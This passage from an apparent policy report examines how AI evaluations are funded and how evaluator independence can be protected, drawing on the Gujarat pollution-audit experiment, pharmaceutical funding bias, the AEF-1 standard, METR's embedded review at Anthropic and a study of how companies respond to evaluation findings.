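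Several companies can also pay into one fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of over $10 million from companies and charitable donors.

MLCommons instead charges companies for membership, and its members include chipmakers, cloud providers and developers of the kinds of system it tests. A member that wanted an easier test for its own product would have to persuade its rivals, who would lose by it. This rivalry is less useful in setting a safety standard, because all the members would like one their products can meet, and none gains from a test that embarrasses the whole industry. AILuminate's private prompts keep members from preparing for particular questions, but don't affect which hazards the test covers or how strict the grades are. Members have to negotiate those decisions, as the competing laboratories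 on DARPA's speech committee did.

### Grants from data vendors and institutes

In *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026), Snorkel, which develops data for training and testing AI, announced $3 million for public benchmarks. Academic and open-source teams can apply at any time, and Snorkel chooses among them every quarter. It wants benchmarks that test agents in realistic workplaces, on long tasks, and on complicated work such as whole software products. Winners receive money, help with expert data, or research and engineering support, so the $3 million may not all be cash. Partners including Hugging Face and Together AI add advice and credits for their services.

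A data vendor gains little from inflating any one model's score. It does have a financial interest in what benchmarks measure, because a popular benchmark creates demand for training data that improves scores on it. Snorkel writes that the best public benchmarks "define entire new vectors of AI development". A team that accepts expert data from Snorkel should ask whether the company can sell similar data to developers, because models may then be trained on questions much like those in the test.

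In the budgets above, building a set of 500 medium agent tasks costs $1.34 million, so $3 million would build about two such sets but leave little money to run them. A team that wants to keep a portion private would probably need other funding to maintain it.

Andy Konwinski, who created the K Prize, founded the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports researchers through a programme called Slingshots. The programme offers money, computing and engineering help, and its first group of 15 projects in November 2025 included several benchmarks. In return, researchers promise a finished product, which can be public software or a start-up. Konwinski also co-founded Laude Ventures, an investment firm. A researcher who hopes to turn a benchmark into a company may therefore start thinking about customers while the benchmark is still an academic project.

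### Companies that sell evaluations

Vals AI tests models on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, using private questions. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan (2026), a co-founder, writes in *Series A* that the company's revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that its number of customers had doubled. He doesn't give the revenue or the share of it that comes from AI developers.

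That share matters because Vals's customers want different things. A bank that pays Vals to help it choose a model wants accurate scores, because it loses money if they are wrong. A developer that pays for an evaluation wants a high score it can advertise, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals results in the documents they publish with their models. If most of the revenue comes from developers, Vals has to disappoint its main customers whenever their models do badly.

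Vals and its investors argue that the market will reward honesty. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote *Investing in Vals* for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the funding round. They compare Vals to auditors, to the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P, and to UL, which certifies the safety of products. In each case, buyers know less than sellers and need a third party they can trust. The rating agencies are an awkward precedent, because debt issuers pay for their own ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

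Reputation restrains an evaluator only if customers can tell when it has been lenient. When the questions are private, they mostly can't, unless a model that scored well performs poorly in their own work. According to Li and colleagues, Vals also limits the number of runs on its private sets. This helps against adaptive overfitting, but it doesn't let anyone check the grading, whereas an outside audit of sample questions would.

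The company behind Chatbot Arena has raised much more. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that this January round came seven months after a $100 million round and that the company's valuation had tripled since then. The company sells evaluations based on its users' votes. The AI developers it ranks are natural customers, and they also supply the models that attract users to the site. Singh and colleagues had criticised its rules on private testing before it raised any of this money. Stricter rules would now risk annoying developers both as customers and as suppliers. But the votes are of little use to anyone if people stop believing the rankings.

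Andreessen Horowitz invested in both companies, and Laude Ventures also invested in LMArena. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in AI developers, including OpenAI and Mistral, so it can profit from high scores for their models as well as from the companies that produce the scores. Even an investor that never interferes with a score can influence which tests a company builds and which customers it pursues.

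### Do paying customers make the work last?

Evaluation companies have a good argument that sales can keep a test running after a grant would have ended. Li and colleagues describe benchmarks as perishable and praise Vals for continually replacing them. In May 2026, for example, Vals replaced CorpFin, a finance test that no longer separated the models well, with a test of building spreadsheets. A company with hundreds of customers can lose several and still pay for new questions, whereas CASP was in danger after losing one public grant. Epoch has a similar argument on a smaller scale, since its commissioned work helps pay for its public research.

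Venture investors put more pressure on a testing company to grow quickly than relying on sales revenue does. The $40 million that Vals raised would pay for the private test with 500 medium agent tasks, at $1.57 million a year, for about 25 years. But investors who value the company at $400 million expect it to become worth much more, which means selling more products to more customers. In its funding announcement, Vals also released a tool for building custom coding tests and an index developed with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. A company under this pressure may also retire a test early because a new one is easier to sell.

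Neither Vals nor LMArena has operated long enough to show that its income will last. Customers will pay only for tests that help them make or save money. A bank may buy a test of financial analysis every year, but few businesses would pay for a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Vals has begun to publish tests of cyber risk and of AI's ability to improve itself, perhaps because such tests attract attention from governments and developers. If that work doesn't pay for itself, Vals will have to fund it from other sales or find a government or charity to pay for it.

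## Protecting the evaluator's independence

An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access may be lenient even if no one asks it to be. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in AI, but researchers have studied the same problem in pollution control and medicine. Proposed remedies in AI include shared funds, stricter contracts and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

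### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change who chose and paid pollution auditors, then measured whether the auditors told the truth.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had made many of the dirtier factories hire an auditor every year, pay it directly and file the auditor's readings with the regulator. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

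The study covered 473 factories. It left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

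Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one, so an influx of more honest firms doesn't explain the change.

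Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. Honest audits seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

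Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests this change helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the engineers checking them might eventually collude.

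### Drug studies paid for by manufacturers

Medicine has much more data on the effect of funding, though not from experiments. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, a non-profit that publishes reviews of medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies funded by manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. For example, if 60% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of the manufacturers' studies would have done so.

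Something other than bias may explain some of the gap, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of the drugs it expects to work. The reviewers found that manufacturers' studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Any bias therefore probably comes from choices those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to compare against, at what dose, and which results to publish.

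The funder of an AI test makes the same kind of choice when it rejects a harder test, and outsiders would rarely find out.

### What an AI version would need

Rechecking reports, as the Gujarat system did, would work better in AI, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second evaluator can run the same questions on the same version of a model. Suppose an evaluator reports on ten systems a year and each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked. If the evaluator slants all ten, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 89%.

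On the budgets above, rerunning two of the ten systems would cost about $3,000 in computing for short questions, $80,000 for medium agent tasks and $1.4 million for long ones. The second evaluator would also have to see the secret questions, which adds another way for them to leak.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies is harder because only a few organisations can test a leading model for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company builds and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client.

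Paying evaluators for accuracy would work only for results that a second evaluator can reproduce. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is close to a dangerous threshold, and a bonus for agreeing would discourage both from reporting an unusual view.

### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund similar to Gujarat's central fund. The leading AI companies would pay into it, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund, rather than the company being evaluated, would choose and pay each evaluator. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting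 fees.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie say this would come to about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion by the top companies. Those spending figures are for single companies, so the result is what one company would pay, not the size of the fund. Five companies in that range would together contribute $47.5 million to $250 million a year. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute has a planned budget of about $80 million.

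The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding, had just over $10 million in total when it was announced. A single company at the bottom of the proposed range would pay nearly that much every year. The fund set a useful precedent for independent management because an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company has little capital spending, so it could owe almost nothing even if its models are among the most capable. Basing the contributions on all spending on AI computing, including rent, would fix this.

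A pooled fund would stop a company from dismissing an evaluator it dislikes, but the company could still stop paying. If five companies contributed $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest would supply a third of the budget, and the fund's managers might avoid upsetting it. Companies should therefore commit their money several years ahead. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a fund works as well when the audited companies pay for it.

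Koivula and Tlaie's main historical example also involved different incentives. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into today's TÜV inspection bodies. A boiler owner who hired a lenient inspector risked his own building, whereas an AI developer may suffer little of the harm if someone misuses its model. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also want liability laws and lower insurance premiums for companies that accept outside tests.

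Any such fund needs a way to decide which evaluators qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Combining these jobs would be simpler, but an evaluator that had a dispute with this body could lose its income and accreditation at once.

### Terms to settle before signing

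Until someone sets up such a fund, evaluators have to protect themselves through their contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations founded and chaired by the non-profit evaluator Transluce, has published two documents that help. The first is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 4, 2025. The second is an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

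The letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator they give access to, or have "other significant commercial business" with it. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals AI, signed the letter in a personal capacity. His company sells evaluations to AI developers, and it is unclear whether those sales count as "other" business.

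A fixed fee doesn't remove the payer's influence if the payer decides whether to rehire the evaluator. Under Gujarat's old system, an auditor could win customers by being known as lenient. An evaluator can reduce this pressure by agreeing at the start on the fee and the number of tests for several years.

Editorial control means the evaluator decides what its report concludes. The company can check the draft for factual mistakes and confidential material, but it shouldn't be able to change a conclusion or delay publication indefinitely. The contract should also let the evaluator reveal who paid, which Epoch AI could not do for FrontierMath without OpenAI's permission.

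Companies will insist on removing some confidential material. The letter would allow this only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A company could describe almost anything about how it builds a model as intellectual property, so the list alone doesn't limit removals much. The evaluator also needs the right to say that the company removed something and whether the evaluation's conclusions depend on it.

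The letter calls for openness about methods, findings, the access an evaluator had and the terms it agreed to. It also calls for evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board without going through management. This would help when a finding is too sensitive to publish, because people with power over the managers would still hear it.

The letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation through lawsuits or loss of funding. But a company can also retaliate quietly by ending an evaluator's free computing credits or not inviting it back. The letter says evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, but it doesn't guarantee access to the next model. An evaluator could ask for a contract that covers, say, the next three major models and that the company can end early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach.

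### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to set these terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes a network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, he considers whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in an assessment. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the evaluators.

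People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He answered five days later with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The clauses he quotes support some of his criticisms better than others.

Bak-Coleman is right that the AEF-1 checklist misses recent employment. Evaluators must state whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was credited in a report that evaluated OpenAI, although the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show the earlier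 job.

Citing the disclosure section of METR's own report, he also notes that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR in 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and METR disclosed more than the narrow question required, but a less careful evaluator could follow the checklist without mentioning the job talks. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would close this gap.

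AEF-1 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This clause doesn't cover control by a competitor, so Bak-Coleman is right that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking the clause. But another clause requires the evaluator to disclose any equity a competitor holds in it. The Forum's later letter goes further and says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Neither document clearly bars a competitor from holding a small stake.

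Ties to a competitor can compromise an evaluator's independence. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds shares, Goodfire could be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is leniency. It could also learn secrets that are useful to Anthropic. Under an American Heart Association rule for comparable cases, an expert with ties to a rival manufacturer may join a discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

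Donors' holdings are a harder case. The clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes deal with control by the developer, competitors' equity and jobs held by staff, but none mentions donors' investments. The general duty to disclose conflicts could cover them, but an evaluator can't disclose holdings that its donor keeps private. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for instance, have not named the non-profit that holds their Anthropic stake. A better rule would require evaluators to ask large donors about their holdings and publish any refusal to answer.

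Bak-Coleman also argues, correctly, that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's incentive to soften its report so that it gets invited back. Better drafting of a disclosure form would not solve this. Every evaluator that a company lets in voluntarily has this incentive, even one with no other ties to the industry. Only a long contract or a legal right of access would remove it.

He expects defenders to say that donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the whole structure, not on whether each person behaves well. The drug studies give this some support, since standard checks of method didn't explain why manufacturers' results were more favourable. But those studies looked at direct payment by the product's manufacturer, and funding from a charity backed by one of a company's investors is a weaker tie. Excluding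 everyone with any past tie would also leave few evaluators who know how AI companies work. Fuller disclosure, with the final judgement left to people who have no recent ties, would meet most of his specific objections with few drawbacks.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, with access similar to that of staff. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many questions remained about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence.

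METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example so far. Six METR staff took part, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to about two and a half full-time people between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. If each full-time person costs $300,000 a year, as assumed earlier for METR, the work cost about $160,000 in staff time. METR had to cover this from other sources because it took no payment from Anthropic.

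METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms met some of the conditions in the Forum's letter better than others:

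| Term | What the letter asks for | What METR had at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Redaction | For a limited time and for listed reasons | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Disclosure | Methods, access and terms | METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on it |
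| Access | The same as highly privileged employees | Internal data, a private risk report and about fifteen interviews |

The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

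The difference mattered because Anthropic used the figure to judge whether its models had reached an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR publicly disagreed with a company that supplied its access and computing, and Anthropic let it do so. That is better evidence of METR's editorial control than a contract clause, though the disagreement was fairly mild and may not show what would happen after a much worse finding.

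Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement. The same is true of financial audits, because auditors publish an opinion but keep their working papers private. But a financial auditor has legal duties and can lose its licence. METR has only its reputation at stake, so facts such as one evaluator's discussions with Anthropic about a job matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

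In November 2026, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, including Goodfire. This is in line with the Forum's letter, which asks companies to bring in multiple evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. The assessors can check one another only if at least two of them study the same risk. If each studied a separate subject, OpenAI would get wider coverage but have no second assessor to notice if one was too lenient.

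The evaluators' lack of authority is a bigger problem than the limits on their access. Bak-Coleman compares them with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for the federal regulator. A plant has to let them in, and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down. METR could advise Anthropic and publish what Anthropic allowed, but it couldn't make Anthropic change anything. Embedded evaluators also can't replace wider outside scrutiny, as the Forum's letter says.

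### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent evaluation does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues collected 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings.

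The researchers classified 211 of these as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a real safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. They judged that 179 of the 211 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific, proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had announced it publicly and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

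Companies may have acted on some of these 154 serious findings, which make up 86% of the total. A company may fix a problem without saying so, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. Evaluators who test a model before release may also see a problem fixed before they publish, and so never report it as a current fault. But if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, that would still leave 77 serious findings, or 43% of the total, without a proper response. Companies could easily correct the record by publishing what they changed. Casper also signed the Forum's letter, so he had already publicly supported stronger outside evaluation.

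Governments responded more often than companies did. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding action in only one case. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the factories where the regulator was likely to impose a severe penalty. AI companies face few comparable penalties, so better evaluations may change their behaviour less than better audits changed the factories'.

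The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. An evaluator can include a small part of this in its own contract by requiring the company to publish a response to every serious finding within, say, 60 days, and to let the evaluator retest after any fix.
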